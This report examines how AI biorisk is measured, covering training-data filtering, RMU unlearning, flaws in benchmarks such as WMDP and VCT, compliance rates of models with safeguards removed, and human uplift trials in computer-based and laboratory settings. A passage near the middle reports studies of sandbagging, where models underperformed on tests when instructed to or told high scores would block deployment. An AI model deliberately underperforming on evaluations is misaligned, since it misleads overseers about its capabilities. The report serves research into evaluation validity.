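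The tests also differ in how much they depend on stored facts. OpenAI's biology tests include troubleshooting experiments and finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. gpt-oss reasons at length before it answers, while the models in *Deep Ignorance* had to answer WMDP questions immediately. A strong reasoning model can work out some answers on OpenAI's tests from general biology and chemistry, which the filter left in. Anthropic raises the same difficulty when it describes GRAM, an experimental method for controlling access to dual-use abilities. It says some of these abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly.

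Even multiple-choice scores may reflect something other than knowledge of the subject. In another *Deep Ignorance* experiment, the researchers added deliberately false biology documents to the training text, expecting to lower scores further, but scores often rose. They suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with biological language to exploit clues in the questions.

Wallace and colleagues conclude that filtering did not easily improve safety, and that restoring the missing biology text might not easily help an attacker either. Both conclusions are consistent with filtering that removed only some of the biology text from the training data of a model with strong general science knowledge, but we can't infer from them how a thorough filter would have affected gpt-oss.

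### Removing knowledge after training

Unlearning does not require training a new model. The WMDP paper introduced an unlearning method called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). Each layer of a language model turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. RMU trains an existing model to produce meaningless activations for hazardous text while keeping those for ordinary text close to the originals.

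The method picks a random direction **u** at the start and keeps it fixed. If *h*(*t*) is the original model's activations for token *t* at a chosen layer and *h′*(*t*) is the altered model's, training minimises the sum of two averages:

total loss = average of ‖*h′*(*t*) − *c***u**‖² over hazardous text + *λ* × average of ‖*h′*(*t*) − *h*(*t*)‖² over ordinary text

The first term pushes the activations for hazardous text towards *c***u**, where *c* sets their size. This makes the activations hard for later layers to process. The second term, weighted by *λ*, penalises changes in how the model processes ordinary text, for which the researchers used Wikipedia articles. They took the hazardous biology text from the papers on which the WMDP questions were based, and the hazardous cybersecurity text from relevant passages on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The method did not use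 the questions themselves.

Li and colleagues applied RMU to three open-weight models. One of them, Mixtral 8x7B, is a mixture-of-experts model. The numbers in the other two models' names are their parameter counts in billions.

| Model | Biology, before and after | Cybersecurity, before and after | MMLU, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
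| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

Before unlearning, Yi-34B scored 11.6 points higher than Zephyr-7B in biology. Afterwards it scored slightly lower than Zephyr-7B, although it kept nearly all of its lead in general knowledge. Large size therefore does not guarantee a high score on hazardous biology, even after a model has learned the subject.

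The method also damaged knowledge that most people would want a model to keep. Scores on college biology held up, but scores on introductory virology and computer security fell sharply. Li and colleagues did not try to make models unlearn chemistry, because they were unsure the benefit would justify the loss of general ability.

Unlearning experiments provide less evidence than filtering experiments about what a model must store, because the model has already been trained on the text. RMU changes only three layers, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that it may hide knowledge more than remove it. Chen and colleagues note that supposedly unlearned knowledge has often proved recoverable. A low score after unlearning is therefore weaker evidence that a model lacks the knowledge than a low score after filtering.

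### How much of the size effect depends on exposure

Accuracy varies widely among models of nearly the same size. *Deep Ignorance* reports WMDP biology scores of 67.3% for OLMo 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and 72.4% for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. Its own 6.9-billion-parameter model scored 52.8% without filtering and 39.9% with the strong filter. These scores span about 33 points, more than the 28-point gap between the 1-billion and 405-billion Llama 3 models. The filter accounts for 12.9 points of that range. The rest reflects differences in the amount and quality of training text and in the training method, which nobody varied one at a time.

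Working out how much of the size effect depends on exposure requires small and large models, each trained with and without the hazardous text. If *G* is the gain in score from small to large without filtering and *G*₀ is the gain with it, then:

share of the size effect that depends on exposure = 1 − *G*₀/*G*

Rathi and Radford come closest to this design. On their two sets of medical exam questions, the smaller unfiltered models were too weak to give a useful signal, and the largest filtered model stayed near chance. *G*₀ was therefore close to zero, and nearly all the gain from size depended on training on medical text. The result was less extreme for text prediction, where larger filtered models still improved on medical text, but more slowly than unfiltered models did.

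For hazardous biology, neither *Deep Ignorance* nor Anthropic's study reports how the effect of filtering changes with model size, and OpenAI's comparison did not hold size fixed, so these results can't show how much of the difference in knowledge comes from size and how much from training data. They do show that exposure to specialist facts in training improves recall of them, and that a model with several billion parameters can still lack most knowledge of a subject that its training text leaves out. Extra parameters help a model retain more of its training text, including facts that appear only a few times.

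The share is probably smaller for questions that a model can answer by reasoning. A larger model with a better grasp of general biology may keep improving at troubleshooting even if it was never trained on the specialist literature, and it may make better use of a paper given in its prompt. Filtering would then limit practical help less than the model's WMDP score suggests.

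## Why a score can overstate or understate what a model can do

A test uses one set of questions, asked in one way, to estimate a model's latent capability, which is the most it could do under the right conditions. The estimate will be too low if the model performs below its ability during the test, or if a real user would give it tools that the tester did not. It will be too high if the model can pick right answers without the relevant knowledge, or if laboratory work requires abilities that the questions do not test.

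### Knowledge, answers and tools

A model can give much less information than it learned in training, because its developer also trains it to decline some requests. It may also be able to do more than its answers or its knowledge suggest, because a user can give it a search engine, connect it to laboratory software or train it further.

A test scored on written replies gives no credit for a refusal, even if the model could have answered correctly. Scoring the probabilities the model assigns to the answer letters avoids this, because a model that would refuse still assigns some probability to each letter.

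A model may still contain knowledge that its answer letters don't show. Li and colleagues checked for this after unlearning with linear probes, simple classifiers that try to read the correct option from a model's internal activations. They trained the probes on half of the WMDP biology and cybersecurity questions and tested them on the other half. The probes did only slightly better than guessing, which suggests that the knowledge was not simply missing from the models' answers while still present in their activations. A more powerful method might have found more knowledge, though, and other researchers have often recovered supposedly unlearned knowledge.

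*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) explains that tools can raise a model's ability well above its closed-book level. On SecureBio's ABC-Bench, where models use software for DNA design and laboratory automation, every model tested beat the median human expert. In three laboratory experiments, programs written by OpenAI's o4-mini directed a robot to assemble DNA with the expected sequences. A closed-book test could not have detected this ability. But the robot did the manual work, so the experiments are weak evidence about what an unskilled person could achieve.

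### Multiplying accuracy by compliance

Dombrowski and colleagues calculate effective dangerous capability by multiplying a model's accuracy on WMDP by how often it complies with dangerous requests. To measure compliance in biology, they used 283 openly harmful requests about biological weapons. One language model wrote the requests, another removed those it classed as safe, and an automated evaluator judged whether each reply complied. The researchers tested the models as released and again after removing their safeguards.

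Effective dangerous capability is a model's accuracy on WMDP biology multiplied by the share of harmful requests it complies with. The 405-billion-parameter Llama model scored 85% both as released and without safeguards, but it complied with 3% of the requests as released and 80% without safeguards. The measure therefore rose about 27-fold, from 0.0255 to 0.68, although the model had learned no more biology.

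The table shows the same calculation for both families, using one of the sets of altered models.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Complies, as released | Measure, as released | Complies, safeguards removed | Measure, safeguards removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 1 | 2% | 0.01 | 58% | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 | 3% | 0.02 | 70% | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 | 0% | 0.00 | 73% | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 | 18% | 0.15 | 78% | 0.64 |
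| Llama 3.1 | 405 | 3% | 0.03 | 80% | 0.68 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 | 74% | 0.38 | 51% | 0.23 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5 | 75% | 0.50 | 79% | 0.53 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 | 43% | 0.32 | 98% | 0.74 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 | 20% | 0.16 | 95% | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 72 | 21% | 0.18 | 92% | 0.77 |

Four of the five Llama models scored below 0.05 as released, but none of the Qwen models did. Removing safeguards changed WMDP accuracy by at most one point, except in the smallest Qwen model, where accuracy fell by 6 points.

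Without safeguards, the measure doubled from the smallest Llama model to the largest. Accuracy was 1.5 times as high in the largest model and compliance was 1.4 times as high, so accuracy accounted for slightly more than half of the growth. But removing the safeguards also damaged the small models. The quality of the 1-billion-parameter model's answers to harmless trivia questions fell from 0.80 to 0.58, while the largest model's fell only from 0.97 to 0.92. Some of the small model's apparent refusals may therefore have been garbled replies.

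Dombrowski and colleagues emphasise that the gap between the scores of released and altered models widens with size. In Qwen models from 7 to 72 billion parameters, it widened mainly because the larger released models refused more often, while the altered models' scores barely rose. A wider gap can therefore mean that a larger model has stronger safeguards, even if it is hardly more dangerous without them.

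Guessing also raises the score. A model that knew no biology but complied with every request would score 0.25. The altered Llama models' chance-corrected accuracy rises from 0.25 to 0.64, a 2.6-fold increase.

A more serious weakness is that the two factors come from different sets of questions. What matters is how often a dangerous request gets a correct answer:

P(correct help) = P(complies) × P(correct, if it complies)

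Dombrowski and colleagues multiply the share of dangerous requests a model complies with by its accuracy on WMDP, which consists of harmless four-option questions. They use WMDP accuracy because the dangerous requests have no answer key, so a wrong reply counts as much as a correct one. If only 30% of the altered 405-billion-parameter model's compliant replies were correct, the true figure would be 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.24 instead of 0.68. The researchers acknowledge that their measure may be too high if models are worse at dangerous questions than at harmless ones.

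Refusal rates may also be a poor guide to danger. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) compared refusals by 32 models with a measure of functional biological risk based on what the models produced. The rank correlation was −0.05, effectively zero, while biological capability strongly predicted risk even after accounting for refusals (0.82). The five models that refused more than 90% of requests did have low risk rates, all 1.1% or less. Among the other 27, models that refused more tended to be riskier, which the paper attributes to their greater capability. Under this risk measure, a model that refuses half of all requests counts as half as dangerous as one that refuses none. This probably understates the danger, because a user can rephrase a request and try again.

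### Picking the right option without the question

Some WMDP questions contain clues to their own answers. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) found that the longest option is correct in 42% of the biology questions, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Options such as "all of the above" are also usually correct. The researchers gave a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model from Google the options in all 24 possible orders. It answered 172 questions correctly in every order, and on 39 of these it still did so when shown only the options.

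Larger models can pick the correct answer from the options alone much more often. In *Deep Ignorance*, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters scored 54.7% this way, Llama 4 Scout 51.4% and OLMo 2 with 32 billion parameters 50.1%. The smallest Llama 3 model scored 57% when it could see the questions. Without seeing the questions, all three larger models answered the same 405 correctly, or 32% of the test. If each had guessed at random, all three would have been correct on about 20.

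Leaving out those 405 questions lowers the unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model's score from 52.8% to about 43%. After correcting for guessing, the score falls from 0.37 to 0.24, which reduces the model's apparent knowledge by about a third.

This probably overstates the effect of shortcuts, because a model may need real knowledge to answer from the options alone. It might recognise the only true statement among the four, or work out what the question must have been. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flawed test questions, has models guess the missing question and counts a correct answer as a shortcut only if the guess doesn't match the original. The 405 questions in *Deep Ignorance* did not go through this check.

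Still, results from the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* suggest that clues in the wording matter a great deal. The strongly filtered model scored 49% on the 405 questions, even though it had little specialist knowledge to draw on and did no better than chance when the researchers hid the options. A method for drawing out hidden knowledge raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores but not their scores with the options hidden. The researchers suspect that the method had found general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions.

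These experiments do not show how much shortcuts contribute to the higher accuracy of larger models in the same family. Measuring this would require options-only scores for every model size in that family.

### Leaked questions

WMDP has been public since March 2024, so newer models may have seen its questions and answers in training. If a model would otherwise score *a* but has memorised the answers to a random share *c* of the questions, its score becomes:

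measured accuracy = *a* + *c*(1 − *a*)

Memorising a tenth of the answers adds 2 points to a true score of 80% but 8 points to a true score of 20%. Leaked answers can therefore distort a difficult test more than one on which models already do well. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), an analysis for Epoch AI, notes that VCT was meant to use questions whose answers are not on the internet.

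Leakage is unlikely to explain the shortcut results. Llama 3.3's training data reportedly ends in December 2023, three months before WMDP came out, yet it had the highest options-only score of the three models. If that date is right, leakage also cannot explain its score of 82% on the full biology test.

Leakage is harder to rule out for later models. A leaked question might appear in only a few places online, and larger models retain such rare text better than smaller ones do. Leakage could therefore make the effect of size look larger than it is. Comparing scores on public and private questions would help detect this, but Li and colleagues made that comparison with only one small model.

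### From recall to laboratory work

A model can know separate facts without being able to combine them into a workable plan. In Shanghai AI Lab's results, larger models scored consistently higher on WMDP but were hardly any better at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

Errors also accumulate over a long task. If a model advises correctly on each of ten independent steps with probability 0.8, all of its advice is correct only 11% of the time. If the user corrects half of the errors, each step succeeds with probability 0.9 and the whole sequence 35% of the time. The same model could therefore be about three times as useful to a person who can recognise bad advice.

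Multiple-choice questions and trials in which people only write plans also cannot measure physical skill. Ho and Berg distinguish this "somatic" tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practising, from tacit knowledge that someone could in principle put into words. But they think sceptics may exaggerate the importance of physical skill, because virologists do not seem to regard it as a much greater obstacle than others, such as access to a well-equipped laboratory.

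Brent and McKelvey argue that models could already guide motivated users in 2024. They questioned Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about a demanding virology procedure, and judged the models' guidance accurate. Yet in the Shanghai tests, Llama 3.1 of the same size found only 12% of the errors in laboratory procedures. A model may be able to describe a documented procedure but struggle to work out why it failed. Expert judgement of a conversation also cannot show whether a beginner could carry out the advice.

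*BioTIER* (2026), which introduces a refusal test, describes a gap between measured biological knowledge and real laboratory capability. Chan and colleagues likewise conclude that models help people more with computer-based tasks than with physical ones.

### When models outscore experts

In early VCT results, the best model scored 43.8%, and virologists who could use the internet averaged 22.1%. Each virologist answered only questions in their own specialities, whereas the model answered questions across the whole field. Any one virologist would probably score lower on the full test, so the comparison favoured the humans in this respect.

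The comparison with experts could also favour the models. If the questions that experts received were harder than average, their scores would understate how well they would do on typical questions. Scores from small subsets are also imprecise. For someone who scored 31% on 20 questions, the margin of error would be about 20 points. The 31% that Reflection AI uses as the expert reference for HPCT also rests on tailored subsets, and SecureBio reported only that the experts' median is below 31%.

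Low expert scores may also reflect disagreement about the answers. Ho and Berg point out that some VCT questions are so specialised that they approach the limits of expert consensus. A model can outscore an expert on such questions by agreeing with the question-writer where other specialists would not. Chan and colleagues caution that even a large lead on VCT does not establish that a model can carry out an experiment from start to finish.

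### How far a low score reassures

Li and colleagues' claim that a low WMDP score reassures more than a high one alarms follows if hazardous knowledge is necessary for dangerous help but not sufficient for it. Bayes' rule shows how much a score should change our estimate:

odds of danger after the test = odds before × P(score, if dangerous) / P(score, if not dangerous)

Suppose that 20% of models could give dangerous help, and that 95% of those models score high on a knowledge test, compared with 60% of the others. A high score then raises the probability that a model could give dangerous help from 20% to only 28%, while a low score reduces it to 3%.

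If refusals or poor prompting make 30% of the dangerous models score low, a low score reduces the probability that a model is dangerous only to 16%. These numbers are illustrative, but the claim depends on testers having drawn out most of what the model can do. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* likewise describes test scores as typically lower bounds on capability.

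A low closed-book score is also less reassuring for a model that can look information up. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* answered well when they were given the relevant abstract. A model that scores low on one test may also do well on subjects the test leaves out. Li and colleagues raise this objection to developers' private tests, which cover only a few routes to harm. It partly applies to WMDP too, because its biology questions cover the release of an agent only through past weapons and attacks.

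Models might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a sceptical review of research on scheming by AI models, describes one study in which researchers instructed a model to answer wrongly if a correct answer might be dangerous, and another in which researchers told a model it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. Both models did worse as a result. But both had been given a reason to underperform, and neither study shows that models do so on biology tests without being given one.

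Developers may have reason to want low scores, since a high score can bring stricter rules. SecureBio suggests that a company could suppress a model's test performance while its capability kept growing. Such suppression would be harder to hide in an open-weight model, because outsiders can run their own tests and train the model further.

SecureBio also stresses that missing a dangerous model could cost far more than wrongly restricting a safe one. If a developer wants to minimise the expected cost, and safeguards would prevent the harm, it should add them when the probability of danger exceeds:

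threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed danger)

If a missed danger is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for adding safeguards is about a 1% probability of danger. In the first example above, a low score left a 3% probability, so the developer should still add safeguards.

### Which biology tests are informative

In June 2025 Ho and Berg reviewed what eight AI companies had published about biological risk tests. They found no information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had run any. Automatically marked question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The most common sets were VCT, parts of WMDP and parts of LAB-Bench, a collection of tasks for assessing AI research assistants in biology.

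Ho and Berg judged VCT by far the most informative of these tests because it covers practical knowledge relevant to working with viruses. They thought many WMDP questions resembled a science quiz, perhaps because its makers designed it for unlearning research. Part of LAB-Bench requires models to find errors that the test-writers inserted into published procedures. Ho and Berg doubted that these errors resemble real mistakes, and pointed out that an attacker could look up the correct version.

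They also found that model scores on WMDP and LAB-Bench had approached their ceiling. If nearly every new model scores high, whether or not it is dangerous, a high score is almost no evidence that a model is dangerous. The top score on VCT was 43.8%, which left room for improvement. By 2026 an open-weight model had reached 56.4% on the VCT questions without images, although scores on this subset are not directly comparable with scores on the full test.

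Companies described many of their other tests too vaguely for outsiders to interpret. In one Anthropic trial, for example, people using only the internet scored 25%, and the threshold for significant additional risk was five times that baseline. That implies a score of 125%, but Anthropic did not explain the scale. Ho and Berg accept that publishing some details could help attackers, but they think companies also left out harmless information that readers needed.

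They concluded that the tests provided no strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. But they attributed this largely to the limits of the tests, and they supported Anthropic's decision to strengthen its safeguards as a precaution. A sceptic could reply that unsuitable tests give no reason for alarm either. The disagreement is partly about who should bear the burden of proof when the possible harm is very large.

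SecureBio, which developed VCT and so has an interest in its use, defends such tests mainly on cost. Developing one costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, whereas a sufficiently large laboratory trial costs millions, and researchers can rerun the test on every new model. SecureBio concedes that the link between scores and potential harm is poorly understood. Meta similarly concedes in its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) that its tests of knowledge and experimental design do not cover every capability that could matter in real use.

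*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of weaknesses in AI testing, includes among its criteria for a test's validity whether its scores can be distinguished from scores on tests of something else. WMDP biology does badly on this criterion, because Ren and colleagues found that it ranked chat models in nearly the same order as general capability did. The survey also cites a review of 445 papers on AI benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. This matters for small biology tests, where a difference of a few points between two models may be noise.

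Researchers also don't know whether test scores predict how much a model helps people in real use. SecureBio proposes looking for "correlates of uplift", test results that track how much a model helps people in laboratory trials. Researchers would record where a model's advice failed to help participants, then check whether a test detects the same weakness and whether newer models still have it. If differences in test scores matched differences in how well participants did, the cheaper test could replace some later trials. Until researchers make these comparisons, nobody can say how much practical help an extra 10 points on VCT represents.

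## Trials of whether models help people who lack training

A human trial measures uplift directly by giving some people a model and others only ordinary resources, then comparing how well they do. Such trials can show whether a model that scores higher on written tests gives people more useful help, which the tests themselves cannot show. They are expensive, slow and ethically constrained, as *BioTIER* points out, so there are few of them.

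### What a trial needs

A trial needs a control group to measure how much a model helps people. The control group also needs internet access, because a real user without a model would still have a search engine. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) note that an early classroom exercise, in which non-scientists obtained dual-use information from chatbots, had no control group. The research organisation RAND assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack with or without a model and found no significant difference, but the models dated from summer 2023.

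The participants should resemble the people who cause concern. Gupta and colleagues set a maximum level of training for each type of weapon, and a minimum for all except nuclear weapons. For biology, participants had to have passed at least one relevant college course but not finished a degree in the subject. These limits exclude people who may have too little training to use good advice, or so much that they may not need it.

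Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they can instead have them answer difficult questions, write a plan, or do harmless laboratory work that requires similar skills. Laboratory work is the most realistic option and the most expensive. Graders should not know which volunteers had access to a model, and researchers should decide in advance how large an effect would matter.

A trial also needs enough people. If a share *p*₀ of the control group succeeds and the researchers hope to detect a rise to *p*₁, a standard approximation gives the number needed in each group:

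people per group ≈ (1.645 + 1.282)² × [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

The first two numbers correspond to a 5% chance of a false positive and a 90% chance of detecting a real rise of that size. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of people needed.

Finally, a trial should test a current model. A laboratory trial can take months to run and months more to analyse, and developers have usually released better models by then.

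### Novices on computer-based biology problems

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without models on eight sets of biology problems ("in silico" means on a computer). The problems included VCT, HPCT, MBCT and World-Class Biology, and longer design and coding exercises. The researchers came mainly from SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests to AI developers.

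Ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English, psychology and film worked through the written tests over two months, alternating between having access to models and having only the internet. Another 47 people, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, mostly did one long exercise each, with or without models.

Participants given models could use several at once, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 became available halfway through, but only 11% of participants used it. Participants had up to 90 minutes for each VCT, HPCT or MBCT question, six hours for a World-Class Biology problem and 13 hours for the longest exercise.

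Access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, after adjustment for variation in the data. Zhang and colleagues describe this as being 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87, and Chan and colleagues repeat that description. But the figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer:

odds ratio = [*p*₁ / (1 − *p*₁)] / [*p*₀ / (1 − *p*₀)]

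The ratio of the accuracies themselves is about 3.5, which is still a large effect.

On VCT, novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with models. On HPCT, they scored 10.4% with the internet and 41.3% with models. On a DNA design exercise that 15 people attempted, the average score was 16.7% without models and 77.8% with them.

Exact-match scoring makes some of these ratios look larger than the change in understanding. If each VCT question had seven statements, judged independently, the fivefold rise from 5.1% to 27.7% would correspond to a smaller but still substantial rise in the share of statements judged correctly, from 65% without models to 83% with them. Zhang and colleagues also scored partial answers on the three exact-match tests, and the novices with models did better on that measure too.

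Models made no clear difference on the longest exercise, which was in virology. Novices scored 58.2% without them and 53.4% with them. The researchers suspect that giving everyone the key published paper removed much of the advantage a model could offer, since nobody had to search for it. The result is also hard to interpret because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

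The novices with models outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. Experts averaged 22.2% on VCT and 31.0% on HPCT. But experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, whereas novices had up to 90, so the comparison doesn't show that novices with models became as capable as experts.

Two features of the design limit how far the results generalise. Only ten people took the written tests, too few to show much about how uplift varies between individuals, however many questions each person answered. Most of them also earned an hourly wage with no bonus for correct answers. Zhang and colleagues argue that this gave the control group little reason to cheat. It also gave them little reason to persist with hard questions, which could have lowered their scores.

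The models' safeguards seem to have made little difference. According to the study's summary, 89.6% of participants with models reported little difficulty in getting dual-use information. The claim in the main text is weaker: 89.6% gave no indication of difficulty in their written comments. Participants who didn't mention refusals may have encountered a few and worked around them, or may have asked nothing that triggered one.

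### Why a model alone can beat a person using it

If people simply copied the best model's answers, they would score as well as the model. On several tests they scored much lower.

| Test | Novices with models | Models alone | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBCT, molecular biology | 25.3% | 49.2% | 32.5% |
| LAB-Bench, biology research tasks | 42.2% | 60.5% | No comparison |
| HPCT, human pathogens | 41.3% | 41.1% (average) | 31.0% |
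| Humanity's Last Exam, very hard questions | 27.8% | 10.7% (average), 21.1% (best) | No comparison |

On MBCT, a model working alone scored nearly twice as high as novices who had models to help them. The novices matched the average model on HPCT and beat the best one on Humanity's Last Exam. The last result is the least reliable, because the study used only 18 questions from the exam, and the researchers stopped collecting data on that exam early after a few participants found some of the questions posted online in full.

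A simple model helps to show what the gap means. Let *h* be a person's score without a model, *m* the model's score alone and *d* the share of the gap between them that the person closes by using the model:

assisted score = *h* + *d*(*m* − *h*)

On HPCT, with the average model's score as *m*, *d* is about 1. On VCT, the best model in early results scored 43.8%, so *d* is (27.7 − 5.1) / (43.8 − 5.1), or about 0.58. The VCT figure is rough, because the model answered the full test and the novices answered a sample of 60 questions. Still, the two values suggest that a ten-point rise in a model's score could add about ten points to people's scores on HPCT but fewer than six on VCT.

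Participants may have lost points by trusting the models too little. Of the participants, 83.1% tried to verify what the models told them, and 51.9% expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. People who lack the knowledge to check an answer may reject a correct one. Zhang and colleagues found that participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better, but this is a correlation and would reverse on any subject where the models were usually wrong.

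The gap between novices using models and models alone can also look wider than it was. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* compares the novices' 28% on VCT with scores of 55% to 61% for models alone, but those scores come from the latest models at the time of the article, not the ones the novices used.

### A randomised trial in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of whether models help novices with physical laboratory work. Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the trial over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people to use either the internet alone (76) or the internet and models (77). Most were undergraduates, half of them came from biological fields, and none had more than two weeks' experience of the relevant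 laboratory work.

The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers used harmless materials and kept the tasks separate, so nobody made a dangerous virus. Three tasks covered the core steps of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus of a kind used in gene therapy. The other two covered basic liquid handling and measuring genetic material.

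Participants worked without technical instruction in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They received goals but no procedures, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant items. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before being randomly assigned to a group. The model group could use the leading systems from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including new releases during the trial, with safety classifiers switched off. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

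Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62.

Models seemed to help with parts of the work. In cell culture, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance (*P* = 0.059). The model group also succeeded about six days earlier on average. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the success rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference (*P* = 0.025). But Hong and colleagues did not adjust for testing several tasks, so one result at this level is not strong evidence.

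The model group also got further through the work. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and found that a larger share of the model group than of the group without a model completed each step, except the final step of assembling DNA. They estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that having a model helped people progress.

### Why the laboratory result is inconclusive

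The confidence interval for the trial's main result is wide enough that models could have either hindered participants or helped them a lot. The internet group's completion rate was 6.6%, and applying the ends of the interval to that rate gives a range of about 1.6% to about 17% with models.

Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of people to complete the core sequence without models and 40.4% to complete it with them, many more than did. For a difference that large, the formula gives about 72 people per group, close to the number they recruited. But if 6.6% succeed without models, detecting a doubling to 13.2% would take about 350 per group. They calculated afterwards that their trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

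The researchers combined all five tasks in a single statistical model that allowed for differences in difficulty and in participants' skill. They estimated that AI models multiply the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 86% probability that the models help at all. They devised this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it carries less weight than a planned test.

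The interval of 0.74 to 2.62 includes both no effect (1) and a doubling (2), so the trial does not show that models help, but it also does not rule out an effect large enough to matter. A trial would need about 1,600 people per group to detect a true 1.42-fold gain in completing the core sequence. A headline that models gave novices "no significant uplift" is accurate, but readers could easily mistake it for a finding of no uplift.

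These novices, with mid-2025 models and eight weeks to work, are unlikely to have had a gain on a typical task as large as the 3.5-fold one in the computer-based study, because a gain that large falls outside the interval. The trial did not test how models affect obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory or joining the steps into one project.

### Bad advice or unskilled hands

Several things could explain the difference between the two February studies, and each has different implications for later models. Better models should help more if the models tested gave bad advice, but better text might change little if novices lacked manual skill or could not recognise healthy cells.

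Hong and colleagues found that models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended unsuitable materials in the DNA assembly task. People with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group did, but their requests were no more often correct. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

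In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (SecureBio and RAND, November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans analysed the participants' conversations with the models. They found that the models often gave incorrect advice, and they conclude that a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. They also report that the 2026 models gave more accurate advice than the mid-2025 models, so Hong and colleagues' estimate may be too low for current models. How much too low depends on whether novices would have followed better advice and been able to carry it out.

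Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, which suggests that watching someone handle cells may teach a novice more than reading a description of it. During the trial, people with models came to think the models had helped them less, while people without them increasingly believed that models would have helped.

Manual skill was less of an obstacle in cell culture than many experts expect. More than half of the internet group succeeded without a model or a teacher, although people usually learn this work from an experienced colleague. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak similarly argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that lab inexperience is a weak protection, because the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. Most novices still failed to complete the harder tasks, DNA assembly and virus production, within eight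 weeks.

Participants may also have used the models poorly. About 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph could have helped a model diagnose a problem. But neither heavier use nor more images predicted success in cell culture, so encouraging more use might not have changed the result.

Chan and colleagues suggest that people with some university-level biology may gain more from models than complete novices, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues looked for this pattern in cell culture and found no significant difference by previous biology experience (*P* = 0.27). This is weak evidence against the idea, because nearly all their participants had little experience and the trial was too small to compare subgroups reliably.

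Earlier laboratory trials do not resolve the question. Hong and colleagues describe the few earlier studies of hands-on work as short or limited to ten people or fewer. One earlier trial, described in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* by Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025), used OpenAI's o1 at Los Alamos National Laboratory.

### Amazon's planning trial

Trials in which people write plans are quicker than laboratory trials, and they can cover weapons for which no safe laboratory substitute exists. Gupta and colleagues, at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, ran one such trial covering all four CBRN categories. Participants with limited training wrote plans for hypothetical attacks. Experts judged each plan's accuracy, completeness and chance of success without knowing which group had written it.

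The trial had three groups. One used only a search engine throughout, and another had a model from the start. The third used only a search engine on the first day, then revised its plans with a model on the second. This let the researchers separate a model's help in writing a plan from its help in improving one.

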